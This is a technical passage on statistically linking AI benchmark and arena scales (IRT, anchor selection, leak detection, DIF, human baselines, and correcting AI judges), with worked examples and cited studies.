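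The common systems have arena ratings from 1200 to 1500, so 1600 lies outside the linked range, and the five pairs don't show how arena points convert above 1500. If newer models get more of their rating from tuning for voters, each arena point above 1500 might add only 0.3 points on the other scale, which would put the newcomer at about 1209. Each point could also add more than the straight-line formula assumes, but the formula gives 1239 in either case.

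Even if the line stays straight, the operator has estimated $A$ and $B$ from imperfect scores. The resulting uncertainty is the *linking error*. If the common systems' errors are independent and of equal size, then to a good approximation

$$SE_{\text{link}}^2 = \frac{\sigma_y^2 + A^2\sigma_x^2}{n}\,(1 + z^2), \qquad z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s_x}$$

Here $n$ is the number of common systems, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard errors of their scores on the two scales. With standard errors of 5 and 20, the linking error is 9 points at an arena rating of 1350, 16 at 1500 and 23 at 1600. It grows with distance from the mean because any error in the slope is multiplied by that distance.

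The newcomer's rating has its own error too. If its standard error is 8 arena points, that becomes $0.595 \times 8 \approx 5$ points after conversion. The two errors combine to

$$\sqrt{23.4^2 + 4.8^2} \approx 24$$

so the 95% interval is about 47 points either way, from 1192 to 1286. Experts would prefer the newcomer's work to a professional's between 75% and 84% of the time. If the operator had reported only the newcomer's own error, the interval would have been 9 points either way. More votes for the newcomer would barely help, whereas 20 common systems with the same spread would halve the linking error.

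The newcomer's lead over T is more certain than its level because $B$ cancels out of the difference. If we count only the error in $A$, the 60-point lead could be between 43 and 76 points, or a win chance of 56% to 61%, which is below the arena's 64%.

Adding the squared errors assumes that they are independent, which is only roughly true in an arena. The newcomer's rating comes partly from contests against the common systems, so a lucky run for system T lowers the newcomer's rating and also changes the link. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, warn that treating linking error as independent misstates the uncertainty of later comparisons. A safer procedure is to resample the votes and the expert comparisons, refit both scales, recompute $A$ and $B$, and convert the newcomer's rating again. After several hundred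 rounds, the spread of the converted scores reflects both errors and their dependence.

None of this shows whether the relationship between the two scales stops being linear. For an important new system, the remedy is to have experts grade its work, which makes it a common system and extends the linked range to 1600.

### Thousands of common systems

Five common systems is a small number, but an operator can have thousands when software scores the answers. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) wanted to know the difficulty of every question in five benchmarks so that a program could pick the most informative ones for each model. Fitting all the questions at once would have taken too much computing, so for HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, they split 5,600 questions into 50 subsets and fitted each one separately on 3,467 models.

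The fit to each subset of questions had its own zero and unit. Every model had answered every question, so Li and colleagues used all the models as the link and aligned the subsets with the mean–sigma method. They then needed an average of only 41 questions to place a new model on the HellaSwag scale, where most models lie between −3 and 3, with a mean error of 0.16.

They also tested the scale on newer models. On ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, they estimated the questions' difficulty from 2,998 models released before May 2024 and then tested 322 later ones. The error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they picked the test models at random. The increase is moderate, but leaderboards mostly convert scores for new models, which an old calibration fits worst.

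### Stocking–Lord linking

When two tests share questions, the operator can link them through the questions instead. This usually involves *item response theory* (IRT), a family of models that place test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a test-taker of ability $\theta$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

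where $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates weaker from stronger test-takers. If every $a_j$ is 1, this becomes the Rasch model, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a question as the opponent.

IRT scales have no natural origin or unit either. Replacing $\theta$ with $A\theta + B$, $b_j$ with $Ab_j + B$ and $a_j$ with $a_j/A$ leaves every probability unchanged. Two separate fits of the same questions will therefore differ by some $A$ and $B$, even with unlimited data.

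Mean–sigma can estimate these from the difficulties of the anchor items, but it ignores discrimination and gives badly estimated items as much weight as the rest. Take an item that one fit describes as $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and another as $a = 0.8$, $b = 3.5$. For test-takers between −1 and 1, the two curves never differ by much more than one percentage point. Mean–sigma would still treat the half-unit gap in difficulty as real. Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord's method, from 1983, avoids this by comparing predicted scores:

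1. Fit each test separately, so that every anchor item has one pair of values on the reference scale and another on the new scale.
2. Choose trial values of $A$ and $B$, and convert the new scale's items to $a_j/A$ and $Ab_j + B$.
3. At a series of ability levels $\theta_q$, compute the expected total score on the anchors, once from the reference values and once from the converted ones.
4. Square the difference at each level, give the levels weights $w_q$, and add up the results:

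$$L(A,B) = \sum_q w_q \left[\sum_j P_j^{\text{ref}}(\theta_q) - \sum_j P_j^{\text{new}\to\text{ref}}(\theta_q)\right]^2$$

5. Adjust $A$ and $B$ until $L$ is as small as possible, and then use them to convert every other item and ability on the new scale.

Because Stocking–Lord compares total scores, an anchor that has become easier can cancel out one that has become harder. Tomokichi Haebara's earlier method compares the curves item by item, so both changes worsen the fit.

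Jewsbury and colleagues used a version of Haebara's method for the Duolingo English Test, whose questions are largely generated by software and change constantly. They fitted each of four quarters of data separately. Each quarter had tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. To account for linking error, they drew 200 plausible sets of values for each quarter that needed linking and estimated a separate $A$ and $B$ for every set. The combined difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data, and their estimated uncertainties correlated at 0.97. An AI leaderboard could link its quarterly editions this way without refitting its whole history, though it would have far fewer test-takers.

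### Fixed-parameter calibration

The operator can also avoid conversion by staying on the old scale from the start. The operator fits the first edition of a test and stores the difficulty and discrimination of its anchor items. When new questions arrive, a group of reference systems answers both the anchors and the new questions. The software then estimates the difficulty and discrimination of the new questions while holding the anchors at their stored values. Because the anchors are already on the old scale, the new questions and the systems are placed on it too, with no $A$ or $B$ to estimate.

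The alternative, *concurrent calibration*, re-estimates everything whenever the test changes. It uses all the data, but a model's published score can change because somebody added an unrelated benchmark. Fixed parameters prevent that, but they also preserve any error in the stored values. If an anchor has become easier since the first edition, for instance because models have seen it in training, every new score will be too high.

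Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) tested fixed-parameter calibration on language models in *Growing Pains*. They used results from 395 models on six benchmarks and 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, adding one dataset at a time in random order. Each dataset contributed 100 anchor questions, which is about 1% of HellaSwag. They predicted a model's accuracy on full datasets to within 2 to 3 percentage points from its answers to the anchors, and the error did not build up as the suite grew. Concurrent calibration took more computation and was no more accurate.

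| Anchors per dataset (six-benchmark suite) | Rank correlation with full results: random questions | Fixed-parameter calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

With 200 questions per dataset, averaging a random sample ranks models almost as well as the anchor method does. The stronger reason to use anchors is that they keep results from different dates on one scale. But Habba and colleagues shuffled the datasets to imitate the passage of time, so they did not test what happens when developers train on the old anchors.

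Their method needs many reference systems. On the six benchmarks, results were unstable with 25 models and reliable with about 100, although 25 were enough for MMLU. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions than the human exams for which statisticians developed IRT software, and that models' abilities tend to be skewed or clustered. An operator who can afford human grading for only a dozen systems should probably stay with mean–sigma, or at most a Rasch model.

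*Dynamic Boundary Evaluation* works with only nine reference models because it uses a Rasch model and has each reference model attempt every item 40 times. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built it for four kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests and resisting pressure to agree with the user. They estimate the difficulties of the anchor items once and hold them fixed for each new model. Leaving out any one reference model changed that model's estimated ability by at most 0.08 on the Rasch scale, or about 14 Elo points.

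Models outside the panel's range were much harder to place. On refusing harmful requests, the nine reference models range from −0.76 to 1.05. A short adaptive test placed a newer model, Falcon-H1R-7B, at 4.91, while the full anchor set placed it at 3.60. The difference is equivalent to more than 200 Elo points.

Wang and colleagues therefore use a program to search for new items that the outlying model passes about half the time. The reference models also attempt these items, which places the items on the existing scale. With 47 such items added to the full anchor set, Falcon's estimate fell to 3.28. The new items measure Falcon much better, but their difficulty is still estimated from weaker models' results. By the Rasch formula, the best reference model would pass an item at Falcon's level only about 10% of the time. The newcomer at 1600 posed the same problem, although here the operator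 has some data above the old range. The scale also has no human reference, since language models judge most of the behaviours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put many AI tests on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It began with Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark had a score, so they relied on models that had taken several benchmarks to connect the rest. They treated each benchmark as one large question:

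$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. Shifting or stretching the scale would not change the fit, so Ho and colleagues fixed the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale GPT-5 scored 2.65.

The current index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and pins two models instead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which determines both the origin and the unit:

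$$A = \frac{150 - 130}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}, \qquad B = 130 - A\,C_{\text{Sonnet}}$$

A line through two pins always fits exactly, so the pinned models show no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If GPT-5 had scored too high on some benchmarks by luck, the index would still show it at 150, but $A$ would be too small, so other models above Claude 3.5 Sonnet would come out too low and models below it too high. The scale also depends on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is pinned. Ho and colleagues listed the June 2024 version at 1.81 and the October version at 1.97. With GPT-5 at 2.65, one unit of the original scale would equal 24 index points if the June version were pinned and 29 if the October version were.

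Epoch AI acknowledges that an index value means little by itself, but the formula converts it into expected benchmark scores. A model that rises from 140 to 150 is expected to go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. The two benchmarks are equally difficult on the index, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so the same rise produces a larger gain. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 20 points between the two pins correspond to about 17 months of progress at that rate.

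These conversions still describe benchmarks or other models. Ho and colleagues made an indirect link to people through METR's time horizons, with models that had results on both scales as the common systems. They fitted a line on about 60% of those models and tested it on the rest:

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{\,3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The relationship is strong, but small errors in $C_m$ matter a lot because a difference of 0.1 multiplies the horizon by about 1.45. The top ten models were within roughly 0.2 of each other, which corresponds to a factor of two in the horizon. Ho and colleagues also extended the line to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, far outside the range of the models used to fit the line.

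The results also show why a single conversion may not suit every company's models. Claude models tended to score higher than the index predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A link from the index to paid programming work would therefore probably underrate some Claude models.

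### Adding people to the index

The index had no human baseline when it launched, according to the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In 2026, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added one by entering groups of people into the original framework as if they were models. It used published human scores on the same benchmarks to estimate a capability for each group. On this scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 2.54 and GPT-5 scores 2.81.

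| Group | Capability | Some of the human results behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Crowd workers: 34.5% on MMLU, 88.4% on ScienceQA |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | PhD-level people outside their field: 21.9% on GPQA Diamond; one PhD student: 40% on MATH |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | PhD-level specialists: 69.7% and 81.2% on GPQA Diamond |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Teams: 35% on FrontierMath |
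| Top performer | 4.53 | Best player: 90% on GeoBench; an olympiad gold medallist: 90% on MATH |

The order is plausible, but very few scores support it, usually two to four per group. The top performers' place depends on one person's score in a geography game and another's on a maths test. The committee's score also includes 79.6% for a finance benchmark, but that figure measures how often experts agreed with each other, not how well they did. The lab projected that models would reach the top performers' level in October 2027 (interval May 2027 to March 2028), but the interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the 4.53.

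The table also leaves out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, which the lab removed because people find them easy and models have found them hard. When the lab kept all 38, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. Average people had mostly taken tests that people find easy, scoring 77% to 100%. The index rates a test as difficult if models do badly on it, so these scores looked outstanding. Experts had mostly answered graduate-level science questions. When the lab filled in some missing scores by assuming that experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%, most expert groups moved back above the average human.

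Better data would fix the order of the human groups, but it can't put people and models on the same axis, because the formula gives the more capable test-taker the higher expected score on every benchmark. If people beat a model on visual puzzles but lose to it on graduate chemistry, their $C$ would have to be both higher and lower than the model's. Removing the puzzles resolves the contradiction, but the claim that models have passed domain experts then applies only to the remaining technical questions. The lab says that an expert-level score does not mean a model can replace an expert at work.

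A fixed human scale doesn't solve this either, because the formula returns a score for any set of answers. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, calibrated 14 questions about computer and phone skills on 6,245 Korean adults. They then had a language model answer as 1,300 invented people with matching demographics, and scored its answers with the human values held fixed. The scores were precise, and the answers were highly consistent with each other. But on 12 of the 14 questions, the answers were far more predictable than would be expected of people on that scale. The questions asked for self-ratings, which differ from a test of ability, but the result still shows that operators who score models on a human scale should check whether the models' patterns of right and wrong answers fit that scale.

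One option is to use several axes, so that people can score higher on some and models on others. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes such a framework, along with follow-up work to anchor its scales to people representative of the world's population. Adding axes requires more human data, which is already the scarcest part of the index.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises the deeper objection that the distances between models on the index depend on assumptions, although their order is fairly secure. The index treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two because it uses a logistic curve. Other curves could fit the scores about as well and would give different gaps. Benchmark designers also target tasks that are difficult for current models, so steady progress on the index may partly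 reflect their choices.

This applies to linked arena ratings too, because the newcomer's 60-point lead is still measured in odds of winning. To show how much better the newcomer's work is, the operator needs a human-grounded measure in a unit people already understand, such as hours of work or accepted deliverables. The link then has to predict that measure directly, and if the relationship is curved, the operator should fit a curve.

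## Choosing anchors and keeping them sound

Every link between two scales depends on the models or questions they share. If a shared question has leaked into training data, or a provider has withdrawn a shared model, the linking formulas still produce a conversion, and nothing in the result shows that it is wrong.

### Middling models make the best opponents

Many AI-judged leaderboards save money by comparing every model with a single anchor model, which cuts the pairings among 22 models from 231 to 21. Operators have usually chosen a very strong or very weak model as the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice matters. They had five AI judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a total of 866,250 comparisons. They then worked out the ranking each judge would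 have produced with each model as the only anchor.

They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A $\tau$ of 0.90 means that 95% of pairs are in the same order, and a $\tau$ of 0 means 50%, as guessing would give. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, single-anchor rankings had an average $\tau$ of 0.90 with the all-pairs ranking. Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, was the best anchor, at 0.957. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the pool, was the worst, at 0.818, and it was also the worst anchor for the other four judges. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom of the pool, was almost as bad.

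Strong models make poor anchors because they win too often. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those results can't show which of the losers was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the share of cases in which two models get different verdicts against the anchor its *informativeness*. If verdicts were only wins and losses, and a share $q$ of the models beat the anchor on a prompt, two models picked at random would get different verdicts with probability of about $2q(1-q)$, which is 50% for an anchor that beats half the models and 18% for one that beats nine in ten. The judges in this study chose from five verdicts, from clear loss to clear win, so informativeness was higher, ranging from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3-mini.

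Low informativeness reduces a benchmark's effective size. Suppose one model gets the better verdict in 55% of the informative cases. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 617 such cases to detect this difference 80% of the time. With o3-mini as the anchor, 61% of prompts are informative, so the test requires $617/0.61$, or about 1,012 prompts. With o3, it requires about 1,372. Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are too few with either anchor, but they are enough to detect a 60–40 difference, which requires 251 prompts with o3-mini and 341 with o3.

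Operators can find a good anchor without running the full evaluation. With ten prompts and at least eight models, the estimated informativeness of candidate anchors correlated above 0.91 with the full results.

However, a good anchor only brings the ranking closer to the one the same judge would produce with a larger budget. The next table compares the judges' rankings with Chatbot Arena's human votes from September 2025.

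| Judge | Single-anchor rankings with the judge's all-pairs ranking (average $\tau$) | Single-anchor rankings with human votes (average $\tau$) | All-pairs ranking with human votes ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

DeepSeek-V3's average of 0.48 means it ordered 74% of pairs as the voters did, and comparing every pair raised this only to 75%. Qwen3 8B agreed least with human voters, although its single-anchor rankings matched its own all-pairs ranking as well as any judge's did. An operator who judged quality only by agreement among AI verdicts would have had no reason to reject it. Even a $\tau$ of 1 in the last column would not show whether higher-ranked models do more useful work.

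The advice to pick a middling model applies to an anchor that serves as the common opponent. Models used to link leaderboard scores to expert grades should instead range from weak to strong, because a cluster of middling models gives little information about the slope of the relationship between the two. The common opponent also has to be replaced over time, since a model that is middling today will be weak in a year.

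### Choosing anchor questions

Testing bodies' rule of thumb is to use at least 20 anchor questions, or a fifth of the test if that is more, and to choose a set that matches the whole test in content and difficulty.

Twenty anchors are too few for most AI benchmarks. Habba and colleagues' rankings were noticeably better with 100 anchors per dataset than with 25. Operators also need spares, because they will lose some to leaks and faulty answer keys. Ten versions of one puzzle shouldn't count as ten anchors, since a model that learns the trick will pass them all.

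Content coverage matters because models improve unevenly. If half of a test is programming but nearly all of its anchors are, a generation of models that got better only at programming will seem to have improved across the board. Weights can correct a modest imbalance. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, divide a benchmark into cells by subject and easiness and give each anchor the weight

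$$w = \frac{\text{questions in the cell}}{\text{anchors chosen from the cell}}$$

Each anchor is weighted by the number of questions it represents. Every subject needs at least one anchor, because weighting can't make up for a subject that has none. With 60 law questions, 20 chemistry questions and ten anchors from each, a law anchor has a weight of 6 and a chemistry anchor has a weight of 2.

The rule on difficulty needs the most adjustment. Exam boards can often use anchors of medium difficulty because one year's students are about as able as the next year's, but models change much faster. In the Rasch model, a question's information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of passing it, so a question that a model passes 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information as one it passes half the time. An AI anchor set therefore needs plenty of questions that current models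 mostly fail, plus enough easy ones to place older models.

### Wrong answer keys

Some questions have the wrong answer in the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for these in the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They used a version of IRT with a floor $c$ and a ceiling $d$ for each question:

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

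The ceiling, $d$, is the chance that an extremely able model gives the keyed answer. Land and Bikel fitted each question once with $d=1$ and once with $d=0$, and flagged it if the second fit was better. This happens when abler models choose the keyed answer less often. The keyed answer to one flagged question, about business etiquette in Japan, said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

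The method flagged 874 questions. GPT-5.4, after weighing the judgements of several other models, found that 81% of them had a wrong key or no single best answer. If strong models share a misconception, the method will flag a correct key and an AI reviewer may well agree with the flag, so a person should check each flagged question before the operator drops it.

A wrong key in the anchor set holds down the scores of better models, because they miss the question more often.

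### How one leak raises every later score

Leaked anchors inflate scores, even for models that never saw them. If some reference models pass 60% of a set of anchors with a stored difficulty of 0, the Rasch formula gives them an ability of 0.41 logits. Suppose their successors are no more able but pass 80% because they trained on the anchors. The formula then gives them 1.39, a false gain of 0.98 logits, which is equivalent to 170 Elo points.

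Now the operator uses the successors to calibrate new questions. The successors pass half of them, so the software records a difficulty of 1.39 when the true difficulty is 0.41. Any later model that passes half of the new questions will also score 1.39, even if its developer kept the anchors out of its training data. Retiring the old anchors at this point doesn't help, because the difficulties recorded for the new questions are already wrong.

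To test for a leak, the operator can write fresh questions of the same kind and give both sets to newer models and to models that predate the leak. With $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for each pass rate $p$, the estimate is

$$\text{leak} = \left(L^{\text{newer}}_{\text{anchors}} - L^{\text{newer}}_{\text{fresh}}\right) - \left(L^{\text{older}}_{\text{anchors}} - L^{\text{older}}_{\text{fresh}}\right)$$

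The older models are included because the fresh questions may be harder than the anchors. Suppose the older models pass 50% of the anchors and 48% of the fresh questions, while newer models pass 80% and 65%. In log-odds, the leak is then $0.77 - 0.08 = 0.69$, or about 119 Elo points. With 100 questions in each set and one model from each generation, the standard error is a little over 0.4, so even a leak this large would not be clearly distinguishable from sampling noise. Using 400 questions in each set would halve the standard error.

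Question writers can match difficulty on average across a set, but not reliably for individual questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built 136 families of simple tasks, each with an original and three variants that changed names, order or layout but kept the logic. For the top 12 models, the share of tasks they got right in all four attempts differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between originals and variants. In one family, however, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three tasks combined. A leak test should therefore compare whole sets of anchors and variants rather than individual pairs.

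Agreement with wrong answer keys can be another warning sign. On the preference questions that Land and Bikel's method had flagged, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. A model that judged the answers well would be unlikely to match so many wrong keys. Land and Bikel think that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it towards them, but it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone. Operators could keep a few such questions in the test without scoring them, and look closely at any model that matches the wrong keys.

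### Questions that favour one family of models

Other anchor questions are sound but show *differential item functioning* (DIF), meaning they are harder for one group of models, such as those from one company, than for another group of equal ability. Detecting DIF involves circular reasoning, because the operator has to match models on ability, and the ability estimates come from the same questions.

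For example, suppose Qwen and Llama models are equally able, but 20 of 100 anchors favour Qwen by 30 percentage points. The Qwen models will average six more correct answers. Matching on the total then pairs Qwen models with Llama models that are really stronger, and the 80 fair anchors appear to favour Llama. *Purification* deals with this in rounds:

1. Estimate ability from all the anchors, and measure each question's DIF.
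2. Set aside the questions with the most DIF, and re-estimate ability from the rest.
3. Measure DIF again for every question, including those set aside, and repeat.

Zheng and Yang ran three such rounds on five benchmarks, using models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They modelled the log-odds that model $m$ from family $f$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$\eta_{im} + b_i + \delta_{if}$$

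where $\eta_{im}$ reflects the model's mix of abilities, $b_i$ is the question's easiness and $\delta_{if}$ is the family's remaining advantage or handicap. A question's DIF is the gap between its highest and lowest $\delta$. Zheng and Yang kept the half of each cell with the smallest gaps. So that no publisher's models influenced the questions that scored them, they chose questions using half of the publishers and ranked the models of the other half.

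The overall rankings barely changed, with a $\tau$ of 0.90 to 0.95 between the full and reduced benchmarks. But many pairs of models from different families swapped places when their scores were within one percentage point of each other. On four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of these pairs swapped, compared with 11% to 25% for random subsets of the same length and make-up. On the fifth, WinoGrande, random subsets produced just as many swaps. No family gained consistently. A one-point lead of a Qwen model over a Llama model is therefore weak evidence that the Qwen model is better, unless the lead holds when the questions change.

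A question can show DIF and still be fair, since one family may be better at the skill it tests. Test developers usually keep such a question in the score but remove it from the anchor set. The family still gets credit for its skill, and the conversion between editions no longer depends on how many of that family's models took part.

### The reading scores that fell in 1986

An anchor question can also stop working when its wording stays the same but the test around it changes. The best-known case is from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the United States. Its 1986 reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds were so far below those of 1984 that officials delayed the report (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). Thirteen-year-olds had done slightly better than before, and officials could find no other reading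 test with a similar fall. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control but could not identify the cause from the existing data.

An expert panel blamed the apparent decline on changes in the test's design and administration. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the school year and had more background questions to answer. Jeanne Chall, a reading specialist at Harvard, thought the decline was real and suggested that schools' move away from phonics had hurt weaker readers. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain such a large decline.

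NAEP then ran an experiment, giving both the 1984 and 1986 versions to pupils in 1988. The resulting report, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues' *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990), found that reading proficiency had dipped slightly by 1986 and then recovered, and that the large fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, adds that the report called the results "not fully understood" and recommended using new questions to measure long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

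A question's position matters less for language models, which usually get each question in a separate conversation. For them, context means the system prompt, answer format, tools, token limit and reasoning effort. Kelly and colleagues found that, on identical tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 92% of the time at maximum effort and 79% at low effort. An operator who changed the effort setting between editions could easily mistake the resulting change in score for progress.

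NAEP changed its procedures again in 2003–04, but this time it ran the old and new versions side by side. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, reports that the results differed by just a few points. This precaution is much easier with AI because the operator can run the same frozen models under both sets of conditions.

### Tasks that people find easy

Benchmark developers mostly look for questions that are hard for people. If all the anchors are like this, a model can score above human experts while failing at things almost anyone can do. Kelly and colleagues looked for such failures with tasks like counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate tasks without tools, typically in a minute or two. The researchers kept a task only if at least three people solved it and its wording and answer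 passed a further check.

Different kinds of tasks were hard for people and for models. People were least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%), while models scored 98% on the mathematical and symbolic tasks and 83% on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. The human figures cover all the candidate tasks and the model figures cover only those that were kept, so only the order of the categories can be compared, not the percentages.

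This is in effect DIF between people and models, the same conflict that arose when the policy lab added people to Epoch AI's index. Including both kinds of task among the anchors doesn't remove the conflict, but it lets the operator see it and report separate results.

Easy tasks also show how reliable a model is. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2%, a gap of 6.6 points. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often each model would get all four tasks in a family right on all four attempts: 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 63.0% for Claude Opus 5.5, a gap of 29.4 points. Which gap matters depends on how many times in a row the model has to be right.

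These failure rates are higher than a random sample of easy tasks would give, because at least one model had already failed each task during development. For comparison, *HumanVQA* (2026) tested people and models on questions about images. On each of 518 questions, at least 85% of participants answered correctly. Eleven strong models all solved 261 of those, and there were only two questions that nine or more of the models got wrong. Questions that are easy for people and hard for nearly every model therefore seem rare unless somebody searches for them. Operators should use some tasks from such a search and some drawn at random from ordinary work, and keep the two sets of results separate.

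The human baseline should come from people whose answers were not used to select the tasks. People scored 90.8% on the tasks that Kelly and colleagues kept, but Kelly and colleagues had used those same answers to decide which tasks to keep. A new group of people would probably score somewhat lower.

### A checklist for anchors

Before admitting an anchor:

- Have a person check the question and its key, and have people who did not help select it attempt it.
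- Run the question in two editions before using it to measure change, and record the prompt, settings and grader each time.
- Screen it for DIF between model families, and check that every subject still has enough anchors.
- For a common opponent, run a ten-prompt pilot and publish the chosen model's informativeness.
- Prefer anchor models with downloadable weights, choose several from different companies, and save all their answers.

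When rotating anchors:

- Keep a large overlap. After its first mathematics assessment, NAEP released about half of the questions and reused the rest, according to Haertel.
- Calibrate new questions while the old anchors are still sound, using models that cannot have trained on them.
- Bring in a stronger common opponent before the old one's informativeness falls to around 45%, the level at which o3 did so badly, and run both for one edition.

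Evaluators should drop an anchor question from the link when it leaks, when its answer key proves wrong, or when nearly every model answers it correctly. They should then recompute the link without it and publish how far the scores moved.

Anchor models can disappear at short notice. Kelly and colleagues had used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their task variants, but before the final evaluation the provider had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An operator who missed such a switch would go on collecting the new model's answers under the old name. When a provider withdraws an anchor model:

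1. Stop collecting results under its name, and discard any from after the switch.
2. On fixed prompts, keep comparing new models with its saved answers. A live arena can't do this, because its visitors write new prompts.
3. Find a replacement that has met the old anchor in many contests, and pin it at its rating in the last fit that included both.
4. Add the error of that rating to the uncertainty of any comparison across the change. If each replacement brings an independent standard error of 5 points, four in a row bring 10. Pinning the average of five anchor models is safer, because a 5-point error in one replacement then moves the scale by only 1 point.

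## Correcting AI judges with a sample of human labels

AI judges supply many of the scores that operators want to anchor, and their biases include favouring long answers and models from their own family. If people grade a random sample of the same items, the operator can estimate the judge's error and adjust all its scores. There are two main ways to do this. The *Rogan–Gladen correction*, a 1978 method from epidemiology, uses the judge's error rates. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), from 2023, uses the average gap between people's verdicts and the judge's.

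### Working back from the judge's error rates

Suppose a model's work either beats a professional's or doesn't, and people's verdicts count as the truth. The judge's *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of true wins that it calls wins. Its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of true losses that it calls losses. If the true win rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

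which adds the wins it recognises to the losses it mistakes for wins. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the judge reports a 70% win rate, and its sensitivity is 0.85 and its specificity 0.55, the corrected rate is $0.25/0.40$, or 62.5%. In 1,000 comparisons, the model truly wins 625, and the judge labels 531 of those as wins. It also labels 169 of the 375 losses as wins, for a total of 700.

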